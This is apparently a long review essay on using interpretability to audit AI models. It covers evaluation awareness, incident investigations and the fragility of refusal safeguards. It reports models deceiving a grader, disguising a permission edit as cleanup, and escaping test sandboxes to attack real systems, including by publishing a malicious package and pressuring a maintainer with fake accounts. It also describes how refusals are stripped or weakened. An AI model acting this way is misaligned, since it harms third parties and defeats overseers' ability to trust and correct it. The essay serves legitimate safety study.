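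In the results for Claude Opus 4.6 that thezvi quotes, Anthropic found "modest increases" in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour under suppression. The later analysis by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues makes this result harder to interpret. On six of the audit's nine alignment evaluations, the model showed almost no awareness of being tested before suppression, either in its words or in the NLA explanations, so there was little measured awareness to remove. On the other three, awareness fell steadily on both measures as the researchers increased the suppression.

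Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that the model was internally aware of being tested in about 29% of audit scenarios. Suppressing this awareness made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and follow harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with suppression, the model showed misaligned behavior less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

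In Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, suppression increased deception more than it had in any earlier model. Anthropic called this moderately concerning but released the model.

In June, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The company said that evaluation awareness had so far produced "only modest behavioral effects", but that the trend was worth watching closely.

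Suppressing evaluation awareness tends to make Claude models behave somewhat worse, and the affected behaviours vary from model to model. A good score on an alignment test may therefore be partly due to the model recognising the test. We can't estimate from these results how the model would behave if it didn't recognise the test, because words like "modest" are hard to compare across models and the o3 and o4-mini percentages come from a different kind of intervention.

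### What else steering might change

Like other steering vectors computed from contrasting prompts, the suppression vectors may encode more than the intended concept. A prompt that announces a test might also make a model more careful or more suspicious of the user. Subtracting the vectors would then remove some of that caution, and the model might behave worse even if its belief about the test did not affect its conduct.

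A loss of caution would fit the Mythos Preview results fairly well. A less suspicious model should be more willing to help with harmful requests, and suppression had its clearest effect on that willingness. It affected deception and power-seeking much less, though a model has more reason to hide these from testers. The explanation fits the Opus 4.7 result less well, because deception rose in that case.

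*Evaluation Awareness* describes another result from Mythos Preview, a chart of six steering conditions in which more evaluation awareness generally went with more misaligned behaviour. The opposite pattern would be more likely if believing it was being tested restrained the model. Six conditions are too few to settle the matter, but the result is a reason not to attribute every change under steering to lower awareness.

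Random vectors of the same length would be a useful control, because they show how much general disruption alone affects the model. But they can't rule out that the model behaves worse because it has become less cautious, since a random vector is unlikely to remove caution specifically. Realistic prompts offer a better comparison. If the model behaves worse both when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested and when they make the test look more like real use, its belief about being tested is a more plausible cause.

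Suppression can also fail to reveal a real effect. A model might represent its suspicion in several ways, only some of which the vectors capture. It would then still recognise the test and behave well, and the auditors might wrongly conclude that awareness did not affect its behaviour.

### The newest models

Anthropic's more recent white-box measure is meant to connect a model's awareness of a test with its behaviour, without steering the model. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made.

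Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema fairly objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. A judge may find a plausible link between awareness and a choice, but that doesn't establish what the model would have chosen without that awareness. The suppression check addresses that question directly, though it has flaws.

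Measured rates may also be too low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges, as a limitation of its assessment, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated that model's evaluation awareness. It adds that the AI evaluators came mostly from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

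AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网. This figure and the 43% count different things. A model can consider that it might be in a test and then dismiss the idea, or accept it and act no differently, and neither case should get a score of 6 from Anthropic's judge.

凤凰网 does not specify whether the 96% rests on spoken evidence, found in the model's written reasoning, or on internal evidence. Spoken evidence seems more likely, because AISI's study was about monitorability and 凤凰网 pairs the figure with an example in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. If the evidence is spoken, the figure leaves out any runs in which Mythos 5.2 recognised the test without writing so in its reasoning.

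Either way, the figure is too high for auditors to rely on the runs where no awareness was detected. *Evaluation Awareness* suggests treating behaviour in such cases as a more reliable signal for Mythos Preview, where they made up roughly 71% of scenarios. They made up only 4% of AISI's runs of Mythos 5.2, and those might be unusual in other ways. Watching the written reasoning more closely may not help much either. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less of it when the company told them that a monitor was watching.

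## Audits of released models and of real incidents

Interpretability has also helped auditors investigate faults that nobody planted. The credibility of the published cases depends mostly on how well the auditors checked their interpretations of the activations against the training data, the results of a second tool, or the model's behaviour under changed conditions.

### Replies in the wrong language

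Early training checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One prompt that drew a Russian reply mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the vodka to champagne, which suggests that the mention of vodka wasn't the cause.

Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) had already suggested that the vodka was not the cause, because its explanations referred to Russian at tokens before the word "vodka" appeared. They described the model as fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian. The researchers then looked at five transcripts, in each of which the model switched to a different language, and counted the languages that the explanations mentioned. The explanations mentioned the language the model was about to use well before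 the switch, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. NLAs invent details, but one that mentioned languages at random would not have picked the right one in all five transcripts.

The researchers suspected that the model had learned to look for a user's hidden native language from faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. The model could predict the language of such a response only by guessing the prompt's original language from small cues that survived translation. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

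This is about as strong as an independent check can be, because the training data don't depend on the NLA's output. The search showed that the bad examples were in the data, but not that they caused the switching. Correcting or deleting them is the obvious fix, and retraining a model without them would also show whether they were the cause. An engineer could have found the same examples without interpretability, by searching for responses in a different language from their prompts, but here the NLA's output suggested what to search for.

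### The tool that returned 492

Automated behavioural tests before Opus 4.6's release also found that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when the output was surprising. In the researchers' example, a user asks for the answer to an arithmetic problem and tells the model to use a code tool. The correct answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. The instructions also said that the user could not see what the tool returned.

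The user got the right answer this time. On a harder problem, the tool would usually be right and the model wrong, and the user couldn't tell that the model had overruled the tool. The transcript also doesn't show whether the model lied about the tool's result or barely processed it.

According to the NLA explanations, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and returned to that answer when it replied. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, not before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive.

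They checked the mechanism with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, before the tool had returned anything, and they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. The graph is good support for the claim about the early calculation because it comes from a separate method that doesn't generate prose, which can contain invented details.

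The evidence about the motive is much weaker. The innocent explanation depends on the absence of deception from the NLA's output at the earlier tokens, but the same NLA failed to show awareness of testing at tokens right beside the model's own remarks about tests. Still, the diagnosis narrows the choice of repair. If the model trusts its own early answer too much, training it to report disagreements with its tools would be better than training it against lying in general.

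### A message to the grader

In a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview, the task forbade macros. The model used one anyway and defined a variable at the top of its script that falsely indicated it had not. The model did not explain why in its output. The NLA explanations described the model as reasoning about the script's grader, and the variable as a trick to mislead that grader.

The script is suspicious even without the NLA, because its false declaration does nothing to help complete the task. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a similar case. Mythos Preview inserted code to give itself an editing permission it should not have had, then removed the code and described the removal as innocent tidying. Internal representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time, and the verbalizer's output described the step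 as a "cleanup to avoid detection". These cases came from early versions of the model, and the final version behaved better. Anthropic stressed that such cover-ups were extremely rare.

This case has the weakest independent check of the three. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied grader awareness further in their even-number experiment, but that used a different model, Opus 4.6, on a toy task, so it can't show what Mythos Preview was doing when it wrote the false declaration. The developer also has no batch of bad examples to delete. If training rewarded the trick, the developer has to fix the grader, for instance by making it check the code for macros and ignore the script's description of itself.

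### Whether Claude Mythos 5 believed its own account

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model searches a fictional company's network for a hidden piece of data. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. A later search found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

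In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet early in its run and eventually published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database. Mythos 5 generally called all of this a simulation in its written reasoning.

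In July, Anthropic accepted Claude's explanation that it had believed it was in a simulation, and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Anthropic retracted this in a longer assessment in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims based "solely on what Claude said it believed". It then examined whether Claude had really believed this. An honestly mistaken model can be dangerous, but better evidence could correct its mistake. Better evidence alone will not make a model safe if it suspects the truth and argues itself out of it.

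Most of what Anthropic learned about this came from experiments on behaviour. It showed other instances of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident separately, and they classified 79% of the outputs as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three places, about 1% of its actions. So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but during the task it rarely did, or its reasoning rarely showed it.

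Anthropic also resampled the transcript, rerunning the model from a chosen point after editing what it had seen. Just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, adding more signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Adding a line that explicitly said the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

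Mythos 5's answers shifted in ways that the evidence could not explain. It admitted possible real-world harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. Its answers also changed over the run. Shortly after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged a possible real-world impact in up to 88% of answers, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did. That pattern would fit a model that had doubts at first and talked itself out of them. If so, it may have been more sincere when it did the most harm than at the start.

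The model's tendency to continue what it was already doing explains some of the behaviour, without any hidden belief. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

### What the activations added

Anthropic then used two tools to look for doubts that the model had not written down. The first, the template lens (T-lens), scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a large collection of text. In sentences where Mythos 5 said, without hedging, that its environment was simulated, the T-lens detected words of uncertainty such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

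The second tool was an NLA. Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulated environment in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of them (19%), the NLA explanations indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. At one point the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, but according to the NLA explanation, a real one had loaded.

Anthropic called these results "inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its beliefs. Even that may slightly overstate the evidence, because the checkout page was real, and an activation could encode that a page looks genuine without the model believing that it has left the exercise. The 19% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the NLA writes "real" about simulated systems.

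The NLA explanations of the model's answers to follow-up questions were more dramatic, and some described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic counted an answer only if at least three of five NLA runs showed such signs of rationalisation on ten or more tokens, and 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) qualified. Anthropic noted that the NLA may just have described the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated and would probably have continued the task.

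A second incident, which allowed a better comparison, involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The model had lost access to its assigned target and attacked neighbouring systems that belonged to strangers. Anthropic asked it 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that the target was real. It answered no 225 times but carried on anyway in 210 of those answers, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing what it would do. Ten of the 210 answers showed the stable signs of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable sign of rationalisation in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

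This control makes it less likely that the NLA's descriptions were random inventions, but it doesn't rule out the innocent reading. If the model decides to stop in its answer, the answer contains no argument for continuing that the NLA could describe. In the original transcript, the NLA showed a consistent sign of rationalisation at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Otherwise Anthropic found no evidence that this model had deliberately withheld doubts. That negative result is mildly reassuring about the tools, which evidently don't indicate deceit every time they are used.

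Ordinary questions and edits explained much of the incident with Claude Opus 4.7. The model said openly that it was attacking a real company, which had almost the same name as the fictional target, and assumed that the organisers of the exercise had arranged this. In reruns, it acted against the company's system 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate (67%). A banner forbidding access cut it to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7's actions evidently depended on whether it thought it had permission.

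Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and is less certain about resampling and interpretability. This ranking is odd after July, when written reasoning misled the company. Elsewhere in the assessment, Anthropic says it has the most confidence in graded results that compare conditions, as the resampling experiments do. Those experiments provide most of the evidence against Mythos 5, and the internal evidence adds a little.

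The search for a cause was less successful than the one for the language switching. Anthropic found biased reasoning in some transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise over training, and Anthropic found no single source. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

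### The incident at the AI Security Institute

Mythos 5 also attacked real targets in a test run by AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

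Anthropic published its assessment in October. Lindsey cites it and the September assessment as examples of the investigations in which the company's interpretability team had invested heavily. AISI ran its own investigation, which is a useful comparison because it relied on behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated replicas of the test and asked the model what was in scope. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

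Two organisations therefore found the same gap between Mythos 5's statements about harm and its behaviour, and AISI found it without reading the model's activations. There is still little evidence on the separate question of whether the model privately held a different belief all along. That question is less pressing in practice if evaluators follow AISI's recommendation to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that the situation is simulated.

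The internal evidence in all of these cases comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other providers, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. In September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in fully simulated tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks to see what the model would attempt. The tests do not show whether Astra took the scenario to be real.

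### The argument that nothing severe is hidden

An investigation of an incident starts from known misbehaviour. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report tries to do something harder, which is to argue that its models have no severe misalignment that it doesn't know about. Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment from the context-dependent kind, and claims that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims:

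- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular processes used to train these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- It is unlikely given the results of the alignment assessment.

None of the four claims is as strong as "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining them. Combining them strengthens the case only to the extent that they could fail independently. A training process that gave a model an unexpected goal might also have made it good at passing assessments, in which case the third and fourth claims would fail together.

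Evidence from activations bears most directly on the fourth claim. Let m be the probability of hidden misalignment before the assessment, and d the chance that the assessment would detect it. If a sound model always passes, the probability that remains after a clean result is

P = m(1 − d) / [m(1 − d) + (1 − m)]

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of misalignment before the assessment, m, is 10%. If an assessment that would catch 80% of misaligned models finds nothing, that probability falls to about 2.2%. It falls to about 1.1% if the assessment would catch 90%, but only to 7.2% if it would catch 30%. White-box methods strengthen the argument only to the extent that they raise d, the share of misaligned models the assessment would catch. Results from the auditing games suggest that they could raise it a lot for some faults and hardly at all for well-concealed ones.

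In its April risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment in the model. Outsiders debated how likely detection was, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, hosted a discussion of Anthropic's claim on its blog under the name "reliability of the assessment".

The summer's incidents are some evidence that d is lower than Anthropic had hoped. The company acknowledged in September that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5, one of the two models the Risk Report focuses on. The incidents don't directly contradict the report's claim about pervasive misalignment, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. They fit better under the report's separate claims about known and context-dependent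 misalignment, and the report lists as a limitation that context-dependent forms may be more harmful and harder to find than expected. But all of these claims rely on the same company's assessment, which missed something serious.

The report came out in mid-August, before Anthropic had finished its in-depth analysis of the incidents, which was still under way on August 31 according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Even so, the report raised the previous report's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator that had also agreed to investigate the cybersecurity incidents, questioned the report's methodology, according to the blogger Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

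### From reverse-engineering to root causes

Investigations like these helped turn Anthropic's interpretability team away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. According to Lindsey, the team now concentrates on monitoring models for misalignment that is not stated in their output and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment, and it continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

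Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems the team could try to solve directly, using experiments to measure its progress. Two leading teams have thus adopted less ambitious goals in much the same way, although the older aim of explaining networks part by part has not disappeared. Work towards that aim produced the attribution graph that confirmed the early calculation of 491.

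The evidence so far is stronger for using interpretability to find root causes than for using it to monitor models. Interpretability helped trace the language switching to particular training examples, which a developer can act on. No white-box monitor has been as successful in these cases, though the Mythos 5 incident shows why Anthropic wants one. When Anthropic tested its new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, they missed that incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

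A monitor that read activations would not have to rely on the model's own account. But the signs of rationalisation in Mythos 5 appeared in 4% of its answers, and the people who found them already knew that something had gone wrong. A useful monitor would have to detect such signs among millions of ordinary transcripts without constant false alarms. For now, Anthropic has other defences against this particular failure. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in tests, and the cyber classifiers on its released model Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

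## What interpretability has shown about weak safeguards

Methods that expose a model's faults can also expose weaknesses in its safeguards. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. Research published in 2024 found that refusals in open-weight models depend on a small, removable part of the models' internals.

The finding suggests that refusal training leaves most of a model as it was. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety-trained model's dangerous abilities as suppressed rather than erased. A model that refuses to write a scam email still has the ability to write one. Some later studies found that more than one part of a model's internals contributes to refusals, but refusals are still a poor guide to what a model will do once somebody has altered it.

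### Safeguards inside and around a model

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the safeguard and can also change it. Other safeguards are separate programs, such as a classifier that checks each request and answer and blocks the dangerous ones. They work only if whoever runs the model also runs them.

Someone who asks a closed chatbot for help with a scam controls only the text they send. Knowing which part of the model produces refusals doesn't help them, because they can't edit a model on the developer's servers. If they find wording that gets through, the developer can see it and improve the classifier that screens messages. Someone with an open-weight model can edit the weights and run a private copy with no classifier and no record of the conversation. The developer can't recall or repair that copy.

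The 2024 finding therefore matters mainly for models whose weights are public. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) puts the best of these only several months behind closed models. The finding would also matter for a closed model if somebody stole its weights.

Getting past an outer safeguard can also make the model less useful to the attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) examined two attacks of a kind that had evaded Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of hard science questions, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

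### The spread of modified models

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, listed over 6,000 models with their refusals removed in this way by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). A US counterterrorism research centre found that these models outnumbered those on the site whose safeguards people had removed by other methods.

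*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) surveyed safety modifications of every kind and found 8,608 repositories, or model folders, on Hugging Face by September 9, 2025, when the site had more than 2 million models. Together, these repositories had at least 43.1 million downloads, compared with 38.4 million for a single popular small model. Twenty accounts hosted 54% of the repositories and accounted for about 86% of the downloads.

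The number of distinct modified models is probably well below 8,608. More than half of the repositories contained files packaged for home computers, and many of these are likely to be conversions of other models in the list. One of the survey's search keywords was "roleplay", which can also describe a model with unmodified safeguards. But a keyword search misses modified models with uninformative names.

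The survey then tested 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, including instructions for fraud, rose from almost zero to over 75%. Model size made no systematic difference, and some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion.

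The gap of 60.8 points is about ten times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the selection of the 20 models favoured large, recent ones from each family, so the 80.0% may not hold for the rest of the 8,608. The five unmodified models also differed a lot. One complied with 39% of requests and the others with 18% or less. The compliance rate also doesn't measure whether the models' answers were correct or useful.

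### Harmless steering can weaken refusals

Developers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations as it runs, can adjust style or format without retraining. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two vectors that a developer might plausibly apply, both computed from harmless text. One vector was meant to stop the models from refusing harmless requests, and the other to make them answer in JSON, a standard data format.

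Both vectors worked as intended. The first cut one model's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the second raised another's rate of valid JSON from 61% to 74%. The researchers then sent the models 400 harmful requests in plain wording, without tricks. With the first vector, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 38.5% of them, up from 2%. The JSON vector, though unrelated to safety, raised the rate for Llama 2 7B from 0% to 11.5%. The vectors also made existing attacks more effective. The first vector raised one attack's success rate against Llama 2 from 77% to 95%.

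Li and colleagues ran a broader test on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models 100 harmful requests while steering them towards or away from traits such as sycophancy and openness. Steering alone typically changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. Combined with simple attacks, it raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait. A trait's name was a poor guide to its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally weakened refusals, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AIs strengthened them.

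How far each vector pushed the activations towards or away from refusing was a better guide to its effect on safety. In the five larger models, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects under one type of attack. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it explained almost none. However, when the researchers removed the overlapping part of each vector, the effect on safety usually shrank by only 15–25%. Either most of the effect comes from something else, or later layers recreate what the researchers removed. Xiong and colleagues tried a different remedy, adding harmful requests to the data used to compute the vector, and had some early success.

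The vectors that auditors use to suppress a model's awareness of being tested might weaken its refusals in the same way. Neither steering study tested such vectors, but auditors could check for this by measuring how much their vectors overlap with the model's refusal direction.

### How much of the harm comes from interpretability research

People were removing safeguards before the 2024 finding. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* dates the first acceleration in modified models to mid-2023, after major releases of open-weight models. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which fine-tuning on a few examples undid a model's safety training, and even ordinary fine-tuning could weaken it. The survey cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it for under $200.

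*TamperBench* provides evidence that fine-tuning also does at least as much damage as tampering with a model's internal representations. Hossain and colleagues tried nine forms of tampering on 21 open-weight models. The most damaging were kinds of fine-tuning, which require no understanding of a model's internals. The one that acted on internal representations had comparatively mild effects on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but it differed from the modification that followed from the 2024 finding.

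The research probably did make safeguards easier to remove. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can now do a job that senior data scientists once did. His company sells safety testing and has an interest in the problem, but the counterterrorism centre's count also suggests that removal became easier. The newer modification has overtaken fine-tuning in that count, which would be unlikely if fine-tuning were still just as convenient.

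The survey found that the number of modified models grew fastest in the second half of 2024, soon after the finding. But jumps in the number also tended to follow releases of new base models, so the timing is hard to interpret. It is reasonable to attribute some of the increase from 600 to 6,000 to interpretability research, but nobody has a good estimate of how many of the people who modified these models would otherwise have used fine-tuning.

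Tampering can make a model harmful without removing much of its ability, so loss of ability offers little protection. In *TamperBench*, all 21 models could reach a high harmfulness score while losing no more than a tenth of their original score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Tampering aimed only at maximum harmfulness cut one model's score on that test from 59% to 18%, and such a model may agree to anything but be of little help. In the survey, only about 3% of the modified models' answers were nonsense or errors.

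The number of modified models is also a poor measure of harm. These models run on private machines, so evidence of their use is mostly anecdotal. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research an attack, but also describes legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and simulations of terrorist plots for law enforcement.

### Why refusal training is fragile

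Defenders have gained a better understanding of what refusal training does. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) called the training "shallow", because it mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Researchers can measure this by comparing the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained model, p, with those of the original model, q, at each position in a reply:

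D = Σ p(x) · ln[p(x) / q(x)]

The sum runs over every possible next token x, and D is zero where the models agree. Suppose a reply can open only with a refusal or with help. If the probability of a refusal is 90% in the trained model and 10% in the original, D is about 1.76. If the trained model later splits 50–50 between two words and the original splits 45–55, D is about 0.005. A large value at the start followed by tiny values indicates shallow training, which does little to stop a reply once it has begun without a refusal.

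Xiong and colleagues also found that their vectors changed the probabilities most in the first few tokens. This may explain how a formatting preference could weaken a safeguard, since an answer in JSON starts with a bracket instead of the apology that would start a refusal.

Interpretability contributed less to the discovery of shallowness than one might think, since D compares outputs, not activations. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the safety training of current models as shallow. Its remedy is to have the model assess the request and record an explicit decision, which then governs the rest of the reply. With this design, the changes made by training were spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision.

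*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses a model's internals more directly. Partway through a reply, the method inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reads the activations there. These activations separated harmful replies from harmless ones much better than those at the reply's own last token, and the separation improved as the reply got longer. A model can evidently continue a harmful answer while its activations still indicate that the answer is harmful. An operator can use this signal to stop the reply, but someone running a private copy can leave the check out.

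### Safeguards meant to survive tampering

Open-weight models need safeguards that survive changes to the weights, and researchers have proposed dozens. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that developers often reported that their safeguards resisted thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but in other teams' tests the best defences withstood several hundred.

*TamperBench* attempted to provide a common test. For each model and form of tampering, the researchers searched for the settings that did the most harm without lowering the model's score on the general test by more than 10%. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. Tampering could push all 21 models above 0.74. Five had extra defences, including one whose training had simulated the removal of refusals in direct response to the 2024 finding.

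One defended model did better than the others, with a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended version's. But the defence had cut its accuracy on the general test from about 45% to 18% before anyone attacked it. Some of that drop came from failing to follow the answer format, but most came from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none reliably withstood the full set of attacks.

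Careful tuning helped against weaker attacks. With one defence, a model's harmfulness score after a deliberately weakened attack was 0.07 instead of 0.56. After the full-strength attack, scores stayed at 0.82 or higher for every defence and model in that experiment. Most of these results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, although two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were just as vulnerable in early tests.

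### Filtering the training data

A model can't reveal dangerous knowledge that it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of several 6.9-billion-parameter models. A keyword search let more than 90% of the documents through, and in one version of the filter a small classifier judged some of the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training and caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

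The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The defences added after training that were tested for comparison withstood less than a tenth as much. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid those defences but had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models could answer questions when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. A defence that disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics prevented this, so the two defences complement each other. No combination they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. However, the researchers note that a person who can find the information may not need the model.

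*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) refines the approach by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Token filtering suppressed the unwanted ability just as well and did less damage to abilities worth keeping. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging because the models in *Deep Ignorance* were far smaller than the best current ones. Filtering also withstood hostile fine-tuning in these tests.

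Data filtering is the most promising defence for open-weight models, but the evidence for it comes from the teams that built the filters. *TamperBench* could provide a tougher independent test, but its first experiments covered only safeguards based on refusal. Filtering can withhold specialised biological knowledge from a model, but it is less suited to preventing scam emails, which require little more than ordinary writing skill. It also doesn't require interpretability, so it is more a response to fragile safeguards than a benefit of interpretability.

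### Probes as misuse monitors

Interpretability has contributed more directly to safeguards for models that developers run themselves. Linear probes and similar small classifiers can check activations for signs of misuse with very little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) presents probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Earlier designs did badly on long texts, partly because averaging dilutes the signal. If 10 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.001. The new designs use the highest-scoring token or short passage. The researchers also combined a probe with a language model. The probe handles the clear cases, and the language model reads only the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. The combination made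 fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini, but they don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting their prompts.

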